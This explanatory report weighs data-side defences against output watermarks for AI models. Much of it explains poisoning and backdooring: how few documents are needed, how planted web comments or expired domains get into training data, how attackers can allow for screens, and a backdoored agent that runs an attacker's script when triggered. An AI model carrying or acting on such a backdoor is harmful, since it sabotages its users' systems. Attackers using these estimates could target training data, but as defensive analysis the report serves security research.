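# Input-side controls versus output watermarking as defences for AI models

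## What the two kinds of defence are and what each protects

Developers train an AI model on data, and people then use the model to produce text, pictures, sound or video. An attacker may slip material into the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, and a model that works as intended may still produce a convincing video of something that never happened. Developers have defences for both the training data and the output, and these mostly address different problems.

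An input-side control is any measure a developer applies to data before or during training. The developer may check the data's provenance (where it came from and what has happened to it since), screen it for signs of poisoning, or filter out a whole category of content, such as instructions for making weapons. Data poisoning means placing material in the training data to change how the model behaves. Its most worrying result is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present, so ordinary testing can easily miss it.

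Output marks identify content as machine-made and come in two forms. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, in the choice of words or in faint variations among pixels, and software with the right key or decoder can detect it. Signed metadata is a cryptographically signed note attached to a file that states the file's origin. The main standard is C2PA, marketed as Content Credentials. Both forms indicate only where content came from, not whether it is true or safe.

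### One model, from web page to published text

Most developers disclose little about their training data, and companies with proprietary models usually share only a cut-off date, a size and the main sources (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a rare exception. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished models, so an outsider can follow every stage. The larger version has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is modest by commercial standards, but the stages follow the usual order.

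The team first collected 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of public web pages. These contained 252.6 billion documents. Software then removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages of unusual length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies, near copies and repeated boilerplate cut that to 9.7 billion. The team added academic PDFs, computer code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles, and removed PDFs, such as bank statements, that exposed private information.

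All of this happens on the input side, and the blocklist and the privacy check are filtering in the strict sense. But the steps for web text aim mainly at quality, and an attacker who writes a clean page of English at a normal length would probably get past them. Deduplication gives some accidental protection, since an attacker who pastes the same page onto a thousand sites ends up with one copy in the data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the exposure to the scale and variety of web data, because the more sources a developer scrapes, the more places an attacker has to plant data.

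Before pretraining, software cuts the text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one, on average about three quarters of an English word, and a typical model has a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of predictions, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of argument from the text, including anything an attacker put there. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages.

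For the 32-billion-parameter model, pretraining and two shorter later stages (one on selected mathematics, code and questions, one on long documents) took about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 high-end chips. The practical argument for acting early is that a developer who finds poisoned data afterwards must either pay to repeat that training or try to train the behaviour away. NIST points to research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

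Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning trains it further on a much smaller, chosen dataset to make it useful. The Olmo team first used example answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the data for these rounds at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining data. A small dataset is easier to inspect, but according to NIST it is still a target, partly because developers may gather such data from many people.

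Fine-tuning is also the stage at which many organisations start working with a model. A bank that adapts another developer's model can screen its own few thousand examples, but not the trillions of tokens the original developer chose, unless that developer published them, as the Olmo team did.

At release, the developer may keep the model on its own servers and sell access, or publish the parameters as an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Output marks are normally added only after this, when the model responds to a request. The generating software picks each token with some randomness, and a text watermark uses a secret key to bias those picks. Signed metadata is attached to the finished file. OpenAI uses both a watermark and signed metadata on images from ChatGPT, because a screenshot or a change of file format can strip the metadata, while the watermark (Google's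 SynthID) is in the image itself and is more likely to survive.

Output watermarking is harder to enforce when users run the model themselves. Once a model is downloadable, its developer has no control over what it generates, as Srinivasan (2024) notes in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, and users can often skip the watermarking step. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by training the text watermark into the model's parameters; Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) list several such attempts in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*. Input-side controls remain more effective after release, because knowledge filtered out of the training data is missing from every downloaded copy, at least until somebody trains it back in.

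Signed metadata can be used for both inputs and outputs. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends the scheme from pictures to datasets and models. A dataset's signed metadata contains a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. A fine-tuned model's metadata lists the base model and the fine-tuning dataset as its ingredients. A buyer can thus check that nobody has tampered with the files since they were signed, but this check doesn't detect poison that was already there.

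### Three different things called a watermark

Researchers use "watermark" for a mark in the content a model produces, the dataset it learns from, or the model's parameters. Used alone, the word usually means a mark in content.

A mark in a dataset lets the data's owner find out whether somebody trained a model on it. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) chose 250 random pairs of words and used a language model to make small edits to a dataset, so that the words in each pair appeared together more often than they naturally would. A model trained on the edited text reproduces this pattern. The owner then collects 20,000 texts from the suspect model and tests whether the secret pairs occur together unusually often. The mark is added on the input side, but it protects the data's owner and does not make the model safer.

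A mark in a model's weights (parameters) helps its developer show that a model held by someone else is a copy. Xu and colleagues describe two main ways of making one. The developer can encode a pattern in the weights, or train the model to give an unusual reply to a secret input. The second method plants a backdoor, so a customer who tests models for backdoors may find it hard to tell an ownership mark from an attack.

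Xu and colleagues classify signals by purpose rather than location, so a signal in the weights that is used to trace generated text still counts as a text watermark. The purposes rarely overlap. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that marks in generated text trace the text but do not protect ownership of the parameters.

### Two ways for a detector to be wrong

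A detector is software that tests content for a particular provider's watermark. Its detection rate is the share of marked items it finds, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked items it wrongly reports as marked. Judging its accuracy requires both rates, because a detector that reported a mark in everything would have a perfect detection rate.

Huang and colleagues set their test for dataset marks so that it would wrongly flag a model that hadn't been trained on the marked data at most 5% of the time. It detected the mark in 58 of 60 training runs, against 36 for the better of two rival methods that also worked from generated text alone. A stricter setting would wrongly flag fewer models but miss more marks.

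The acceptable false positive rate depends on the consequences of an accusation. Srinivasan doubts that even 1% is good enough for education or spam filtering. At that rate, a university that ran 10,000 honest essays through a detector would wrongly flag about 100.

Screening of training data has the same two rates, but the more harmful mistake is the opposite one, letting a poisoned page through. A screen that wrongly threw out 1% of Olmo 3's web documents would lose 97 million pages, and the model would probably be hardly any worse.

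A file may be AI-generated even if a watermark detector finds nothing. Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. The tool covers four companies, but a clean scan cannot prove that a file is human-made, as Rijo (2026) stresses in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. OpenAI similarly warns that its own checking tool looks only for OpenAI's signals, so a file with no detected signal may have come from another company's model or been made before OpenAI began adding its signals.

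### Which defence answers which threat

| Threat | Input-side control | Output mark |
|---|---|---|
| A poisoned model | The main defence: check sources, screen the data | No protection; the bad output carries the mark too |
| A model that knows dangerous things | Filtering can keep the knowledge out | No protection; marked instructions work as well as unmarked ones |
| A deepfake from a sound model | Little help; ordinary footage is enough to learn from | The main defence of the two, if the mark survives and somebody checks |
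| Machine text passed off as human | Practically none | Useful, but weaker where the wording leaves little choice, as in code |
| Unauthorised copying of a model | None | None if someone copies the weights; possible traces if someone trains on the outputs |

Neither kind of defence is well suited to preventing someone from copying the model itself. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The head of the French company Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a business partner. Xu and colleagues use the case to argue for marks in the weights. Such a mark would not have stopped the leak either, but it could have shown whose model it was without Mistral's confirmation. A model can also be copied by distillation, which means training a new model on its answers without access to its weights.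 A watermark in those answers can leave a faint trace in the new model.

People most often confuse the poisoning and deepfake rows, so each needs an example. Suppose an investment firm fine-tunes a model to summarise company reports, using data that, unknown to the firm, have been poisoned. Whenever a report names one particular company, the summary leaves out the bad news. NIST describes attacks of this kind, in which a trigger phrase makes a model summarise wrongly. Suppose also that the detector finds the watermark in every summary and never raises a false alarm. The analysts learn only that a machine wrote the summaries, which they already knew. The watermark would become useful only after somebody discovered the fault and wanted to find every document the model had written. To prevent the harm, the firm needed to check who supplied the fine-tuning data and screen the data before training.

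A video model trained on no harmful material can still generate a fake clip of a mayor accepting an envelope of cash, because it learned from ordinary footage of faces, hands and offices. A filter strict enough to prevent this would have to remove much of the footage the model needs to produce video of people at all. If the provider watermarks its videos and the watermark survives compression and re-uploading, a newsroom can run the clip through the provider's detector and learn that it is synthetic. The detector won't flag a clip from an open-weight model that adds no watermark, so the newsroom would still have to ask who filmed it, where and when.

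## Estimating how much poisoned data an attacker needs

A developer deciding how much to spend on checking training data needs to estimate how many poisoned documents it takes to change a model's behaviour, and what fraction of the documents an attacker plants on the web would end up in the training data. Researchers have published figures for both, but the figures come from separate experiments on fairly small models and are hard to combine.

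### How a model learns a backdoor

A model learns a backdoor through ordinary next-token prediction, one batch of text at a time. Suppose a few hundred training documents contain an odd string of characters that is always followed by nonsense. Training on each one makes the model slightly more likely to predict nonsense after that string. The clean documents provide no counterexamples, even if there are billions of them, because they don't contain the string. The model still predicts ordinary text normally.

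On this account, clean data shouldn't dilute the poison much. But researchers used to describe attacks by the share of the data an attacker controlled. Zhang and colleagues (2024), for example, used 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needed a fixed share would have to write and plant more documents, which made the largest models look safest.

### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that reasoning by pretraining 72 models from scratch. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset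 and ran every combination three times. The documents were meant to plant a crude backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a score for how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The team tested no amounts in between, so the threshold for this backdoor is between 100 and 250 documents.

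The average poisoned document was 1,680 tokens long, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, and 420,000 divided by 260 billion is 0.00016%. The same sum for each size, next to the number of documents an attacker would need to reach the older 0.1% yardstick, looks like this:

| Model size | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
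|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The dataset grows more than twentyfold from the top row to the bottom, but in the experiments the attacker didn't need any more poisoned documents. The attacker's work depends on how many documents they have to write and place, not on the share of the dataset those documents make up, and a bigger dataset only adds places to put them. A tiny share also makes the poison harder for a defender to find, since someone who spot-checks a few thousand pages of a dataset like the one in the bottom row will almost certainly see none.

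Gibberish might be a special case, so the team tried a second behaviour, switching from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, a publicly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had seen, almost regardless of the share. In one set of runs, the model needed about four batches made up entirely of poison, or some 4,000 samples, compared with 250 for gibberish. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because packing poison densely into batches makes it less efficient. Still, "near-constant" means only that the number stays about the same as the clean data grow, and it may be quite different for different behaviours.

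The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made the language switch succeed more than 80% of the time in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The number needed did depend on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. In the 1,000-example dataset, the attack needed from 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

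The title includes the word "near" because the number of poisoned examples needed grew slightly with dataset size in the fine-tuning results. The formula the team fitted for GPT-3.5 implies that an attacker would need about five more poisoned examples for a dataset 100 times as large. The team warns that other formulas would fit the same points, so the figure of five is only a rough guide to how little dataset size matters.

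The backdoors partly faded. When the team trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor weakened slowly from near-perfect success. The speed depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the team had only three mixtures to compare, so it drew no general rule. It didn't run the same test on the gibberish backdoor. Clean fine-tuning worked better. If all the poison came at the start, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought success close to zero. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30%, but whoever chose those examples already knew which behaviour to train away, which a real defender usually wouldn't know.

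### From a web comment to the training data

Planted text affects a model only if a developer trains on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often text planted in public web comments would reach training data. They inserted their own text into saved copies of Common Crawl pages, without posting anything on real sites, by replacing existing text. They then ran the pages through the filters used to build Dolma 3, the dataset for Olmo 3.

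Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that turns a web page into plain text kept the planted comment in 71.9% of cases. Then came the filters. Rules about length, symbols and repetition let through 28.8% of the remaining pages, a language check passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, which makes 5.5% for the three together. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends in the training data is the product of the stages:

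0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would therefore have to try to poison about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get 250 documents included. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could manage that volume. They also point out that 0.13% of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%).

The figure of 190,000 can overstate the attacker's work, because most of those attempts end at once on pages without comments and only about 6,500 comments would go up. But the attacker may also need more attempts than that. The 3.4% includes every page with comments, and in the team's own count of commenting platforms, only about 23% of such pages allowed posting without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need more than 800,000 attempts, and spam protection that a saved copy doesn't reveal would increase the number further. The estimate also rests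 on one set of filters, and the large commercial developers may use stricter ones.

A bigger difficulty is that the 250 and the 0.13% describe different kinds of text. Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while a poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiments was more than thirty times as long and contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish. Neither team tested whether 250 short comments would plant a backdoor. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this step, only 1.2% of gibberish backdoors survived, compared with 65.3% of fluent false claims. The 190,000 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate for getting text into the data, and that text might not work once it is there.

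The team did test whether planted comments change a model, but with a different sort of poison. The poisoned texts favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and had no trigger. The team trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often they preferred the favoured name on questions they hadn't seen. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred that name 71.5% of the time, up from 52.5%. With 0.001% poisoned, it did so 63.7% of the time. For that model, 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 in the gibberish experiments, but an attacker would need some 10,000 short comments to reach it.

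Instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example answers) then removed most of the effect in the larger models. With 0.1% poisoned data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept 14%, which left it 2.6 percentage points above a clean model of the same size. When the planted text looked like ordinary prose, with no question-and-answer labels, no measurable shift remained at that size. This suggests that planting opinions in comment sections would have little effect on such a model.

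### Does the constant count hold up?

Souly and colleagues found the near-constant count by experiment. Applying it to untested models would be safer if a theory also predicted it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) come closest to offering such a theory in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, where they study how much worse a model gets at ordinary text as the poisoned share, ε, grows. In their training runs, on models up to 1.3 billion parameters, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed a power law, Cε^a, whose exponent a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time.

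Halder and colleagues show that a fractional exponent is unexpected. If training responds smoothly to poison, a clean model sits at a minimum of the error, and a small poisoned share ε shifts it by a distance proportional to ε. Error near a minimum rises with the square of the distance, so the exponent should be 2. To get a fractional exponent, they assume that rare, extreme examples contain much of the information to be learned. Capping the influence of these examples during training loses some of that information, while leaving it uncapped gives poison more influence, so the best cap depends on how much poison there is. In their simplified model, where q describes how quickly extreme examples thin out, the damage grows as ε^(q/(q+2)) when the parameters and the data grow in proportion, and as ε^(2−2/q) when data are plentiful. At q = 2 the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the poisoned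 share a hundredfold cuts the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. With an exponent of 2, it would cut the damage ten-thousandfold.

This comparison neither strengthens nor weakens the finding that an attacker needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents. The theory describes general damage to a model, which clearly depends on the poisoned share of the training data. A well-made backdoor doesn't change how the model handles ordinary text, so perplexity on clean text is a poor measure of whether the backdoor works. Halder and colleagues also caution that the power law may not hold for very small shares, such as that of 250 documents.

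*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) presents a more direct challenge, because adding clean data made the poison more effective in its fine-tuning experiments. The team told one copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when the output is unrelated to those traits. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction. With this data included, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training steps on Michael's lists alone had no such effect.

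The likely reason is that poison on its own is ambiguous. The number-list task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German, and it mostly settles on the task. Clean lists for other users show that the task alone doesn't go with German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression formula for the strength of the learned trait:

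L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + m × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and m runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that match the poison except for the trigger. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 alone and 0.76 alongside 100,000 matching clean ones. L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p) however much clean data is added, so the formula also implies that the attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, that minimum was about 500.

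The effect also occurs with data other than number lists. Small image classifiers misread marked digits 9.8% of the time after training on the poison alone, and 60.5% of the time when clean digits of the same kind were added. In another test, the poison was a set of answers that cheat on a task, paired with an instruction to cheat. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful replies under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. Unrelated clean data had a much smaller effect, and in the German experiment a general set of instructions and answers had none.

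This is fairly easy to reconcile with the 250-document result. A pretraining dataset already holds billions of clean pages without the trigger, which probably provide the necessary contrast from the start, so adding more changes little. It is harder to explain why Clarke and colleagues saw the effect weaken again when clean data became so plentiful that a batch held fewer than one poisoned example on average. The attack still succeeded in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, which had far fewer than one per batch. Neither paper explains the difference. In practice, a count of poisoned examples is a minimum, and whether the attack works above it can depend on the rest of the data. Someone who tests a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

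### Larger models and harder behaviours

Producing gibberish is one of the simplest backdoors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a much more damaging one in an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands on a user's computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The team poisoned only the pretraining data, which was 100 billion tokens for each of three model sizes, then fine-tuned the models on clean data in three rounds.

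The backdoor survived all three rounds when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's own request, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The 1.7-billion and 0.6-billion-parameter agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string planted in the material the agent was reading, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned agents on capability tests.

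But 0.1% here means about half a million documents. The team also tried 2,500 documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, and the largest agent then issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. The exact value means little, because it comes from a single run and a run with twenty times as much poison scored 0.8%. Both runs used the weaker, rare-string trigger, and nobody has reported results for 2,500 documents with the stronger one. The evidence so far suggests that an attacker needs considerably more poison to cause a harmful action that survives fine-tuning than to make a base model produce gibberish, but there is no figure for how much more.

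Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger with model size, while the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' models faded faster in larger ones. The two results may be compatible. Instruction tuning covers many everyday questions, so it can often overwrite a general preference, but clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't correct the behaviour it sets off. Neither team tested this explanation. If it's right, developers should worry less about poisoning that shifts a model's general opinions during pretraining and more about behaviour tied to a trigger.

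All of these experiments were much smaller than the training of a leading commercial model. The largest used a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. Even Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 23 times as large, and 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents would make up 0.000007% of it. Extrapolating to larger models is defensible for simple backdoors, because the number of documents required did not visibly rise across their datasets, which spanned a 43-fold range in size. For complex behaviours there is no trend to extrapolate. Hu and colleagues planted one fixed command and leave open whether an attacker could plant an adaptable behaviour, such as making a coding model insert a different flaw into each program it edits. A cautious developer would assume that a few hundred documents are enough for a simple backdoor at any scale, and would treat the number needed for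 a complex one as unknown rather than assume it is high.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

There is little evidence that anyone has poisoned a widely used model. The papers above show that attacks work on models the researchers trained or fine-tuned themselves, but none reports a backdoor in a model as its developer released it. Some artists poison their own pictures, but they do it to deter copying rather than to sabotage a model.

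The most frequently cited case is the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, summarises the accusations against it. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a coordinated group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. Later investigators, including the American Sunlight Project, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024 and inferred that it was aimed mainly at software gathering training data rather than at human readers, a tactic they called "LLM grooming". In an audit for the media-rating company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false narratives in about a third of their responses.

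The dispute is over how the falsehoods got into those answers. Developers may have scraped the network's articles and trained the models on them, or the chatbots may have found the articles through live search. Many chatbots search the web while answering, and when few reputable outlets have covered an obscure claim, the network's pages may be most of what a search returns. A model trained only on clean data could then still repeat the claim.

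The one-third figure can't settle this because it measures only what the chatbots said, not where they got it. *LLMs as information warriors?* (2024), an earlier audit, had the same problem. Researchers gave 28 prompts about Kremlin narratives to Google's, Microsoft's and Perplexity's chatbots in October 2023 and again in May 2024. All three chatbots were connected to a search engine, and Google replaced its chatbot's underlying model between the rounds. A change in the answers could have come from the search results, the new model or both.

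The laboratory findings somewhat favour live search over training as the source of the false claims. The network's output is untriggered persuasion, the kind of poison that instruction tuning mostly removed in Graf and colleagues' larger models. But those models were tiny by commercial standards, and 3.6 million articles is a lot of text, so the claims could still have come from training. A fairly simple experiment would be to ask the same model the same questions with search switched off. If the false claims largely disappear, search was supplying them.

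Which defence is worthwhile depends on whether the network's articles reach a chatbot through training or retrieval. The TildeOpen developers excluded the network's domains from their training data, along with others under EU sanctions. This keeps those sites out of training, but a chatbot built on the model could still fetch the same articles when a user asks about them.

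## Securing the sources of training data and screening for poison

Developers can exclude a propaganda network's websites, as the TildeOpen developers did, only after somebody has exposed the network. Guarding against sources that nobody suspects takes a longer, six-step procedure.

| Step | What it catches | Main cost | Sign that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and record sources | Sources already known to be bad | Staff time; less data to train on | Nobody can trace a suspicious document to its supplier |
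| Freeze and hash the data | Any change after hashing | Storage; files lost over harmless changes | None, if the poison was there before hashing |
| Verify signatures | Changes by anyone without the signer's key | Managing keys | None, if the signer was careless or dishonest |
| Screen the content | Repeated, garbled or unusual text; some false claims | Computing time; good data thrown away | Later tests find a backdoor, or the model is weak on a subject the screen removed |
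| Test the trained model | Some backdoors that screening missed | Computing time; access to the weights | Users set off a backdoor, or the developer rejects a sound model |
| Repair or retrain | The fault that testing found | Anything from brief fine-tuning to a new training run | The trigger, or something close to it, still works |

The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (May 2025) gives guidance on most of these steps, mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. The agency issued it jointly with the FBI, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and counterpart agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

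### Sources that change after someone has checked them

The agencies advise taking data from authoritative sources where possible, and logging each item's origin and every later change in a signed record that can be added to but not rewritten. If a poisoned document is found, the developer can use the log to identify and remove everything else from the same supplier, but the log can't detect the poison itself.

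A known source can still supply poisoned data if its content changes. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and users download the pictures from those addresses. Publishers do this because storing the pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. But the picture at an address may change after the publisher has looked at it. If a site's owner stops paying for the domain name, anyone can buy it and put up something else.

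Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that for $60 they could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of several hundred million captioned pictures. In a simulated attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. The team also bought some of the domains, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 dataset downloads in six months that a real attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

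Wikipedia has a related weakness. It takes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule, and developers train on them, so a malicious edit made shortly before a snapshot can remain in it even if an editor removes the edit minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, though the estimate ignores the limits and bans that Wikipedia would probably impose. They proposed taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while moderators' corrections come in. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%.

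Ordinary web crawls are harder to protect because they have no moderators and no original version that anyone has vouched for. The agencies suggest trusting a claim only if it appears on many different sites, and they advise organisations that can't check the data themselves to avoid web crawls for now. But a single network can run many sites, and the Pravda network had more than 190. Developers who use the agencies' method should therefore count owners rather than domains, and do it before deduplication removes the repeats.

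### Hashes and signatures

A hash protects a listed picture from being swapped after someone computes the hash. The publisher lists the hash beside the picture's address, and whoever downloads the picture recomputes the hash and discards the file if the two hashes differ. Carlini and colleagues consider this perfect protection against swapped content.

Strict hash checking is also wasteful, because any change to a file changes its hash. The team found that about 2.9 million of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset were still online at the same addresses in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably just been resized or converted to a new file format. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but attackers can craft pictures that fool it.

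A hash can't reveal poison that was already there when it was computed, so the publisher has to compute hashes when it first collects and examines the pictures. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release attackers could have bought expired domains holding 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000. Hashes computed that day would have matched whatever those domains were serving by then, including any poisoned pictures.

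Publishing hashes helps only if downloaders check them. Two older face datasets came with hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that nearly all the tools used to download them did not check the hashes. After the team's warning, six of the ten datasets in the original study began publishing hashes, and the team added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

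A developer that stores its own copy of the data can hash it and check the hash before each training run to detect tampering by an insider or an intruder. The agencies say the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database if the check fails.

An intruder who can replace a file may be able to replace its listed hash too. A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to a key that the intruder doesn't have. The agencies recommend that the supplier sign the original data and that anyone who later changes it sign the new version. C2PA's guidance is to put the signed metadata for text and binary datasets in a separate "sidecar" file, because these formats have no room for an embedded signature. For a dataset of many files, one signed list can hold all the hashes. C2PA also recommends separate signed lists for the training, test and evaluation portions, because someone can corrupt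 a model by moving items between portions or changing the order in which the model trains on them.

A valid signature is only as trustworthy as the signer. The agencies suggest that buyers consider requiring formal certification that a dataset or model contains no known compromised data, but an honest supplier who never checked for poison could sign that certification in good faith.

### Screening the content

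Deduplication is the easiest screen to run. Software removes exact copies by comparing hashes and near copies by measuring how much text two documents share. The agencies recommend it mainly because repeated data distort a model's learning. It stops poisoned pages only when their text is repeated, so differently worded versions of the same message get through.

A quality classifier is a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text that people have judged good. It rejects a lot of crude poison by accident, and in Graf and colleagues' tests it stopped about half of the planted comments that reached it. Outlier detection measures features such as vocabulary, length or predictability and flags documents far from the norm, so it doesn't need examples of good text. It can detect gibberish but is likely to miss a fluent false claim about a car maker, which looks like any other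 opinion about cars.

The usefulness of a screen depends heavily on the size of the dataset. Suppose a screen catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Applied to Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents, of which 250 are poisoned, it would flag about 97 million documents, and only 225 of them would be poison. Nobody could review that many, so the developer would have to discard them all. The 25 poisoned documents left over would probably be too few for even a simple backdoor. But an attacker who expects the screen can plant more. If a screen catches a share d of the poison, an attacker who needs N documents to survive must get

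N / (1 − d)

documents as far as the screen. At a 90% catch rate that means 2,500 instead of 250, and at 99% it means 25,000. The formula assumes that the screen catches each document independently. An attacker who finds one style of text that always passes needs no extra documents at all.

Screening works better on fine-tuning data. The same 1% error rate on 10,000 examples produces about 100 false alarms, which one person can read in an afternoon. The dataset is also small enough for a language model to read every example. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes one way to do this for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. A language model first predicts from sample rows how fine-tuning on the whole dataset would go wrong. A classifier then judges, for each row, whether many rows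 like it would contribute to the problem.

Experiments have cast doubt on the agencies' advice to add clean data until it outnumbers a small amount of poison and the model "forgets" the poison. Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples an attack needed, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments it made the attack stronger. Clean data may still help against false claims that have no trigger, but a developer shouldn't count on it to stop a backdoor.

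### Checking against medical knowledge

Detecting fluent false claims requires comparing them with something known to be true. Alber and colleagues tried this for medicine in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public collection of training text, by inserting medical misinformation written by a language model. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, which an attacker could hide in a web page's invisible code.

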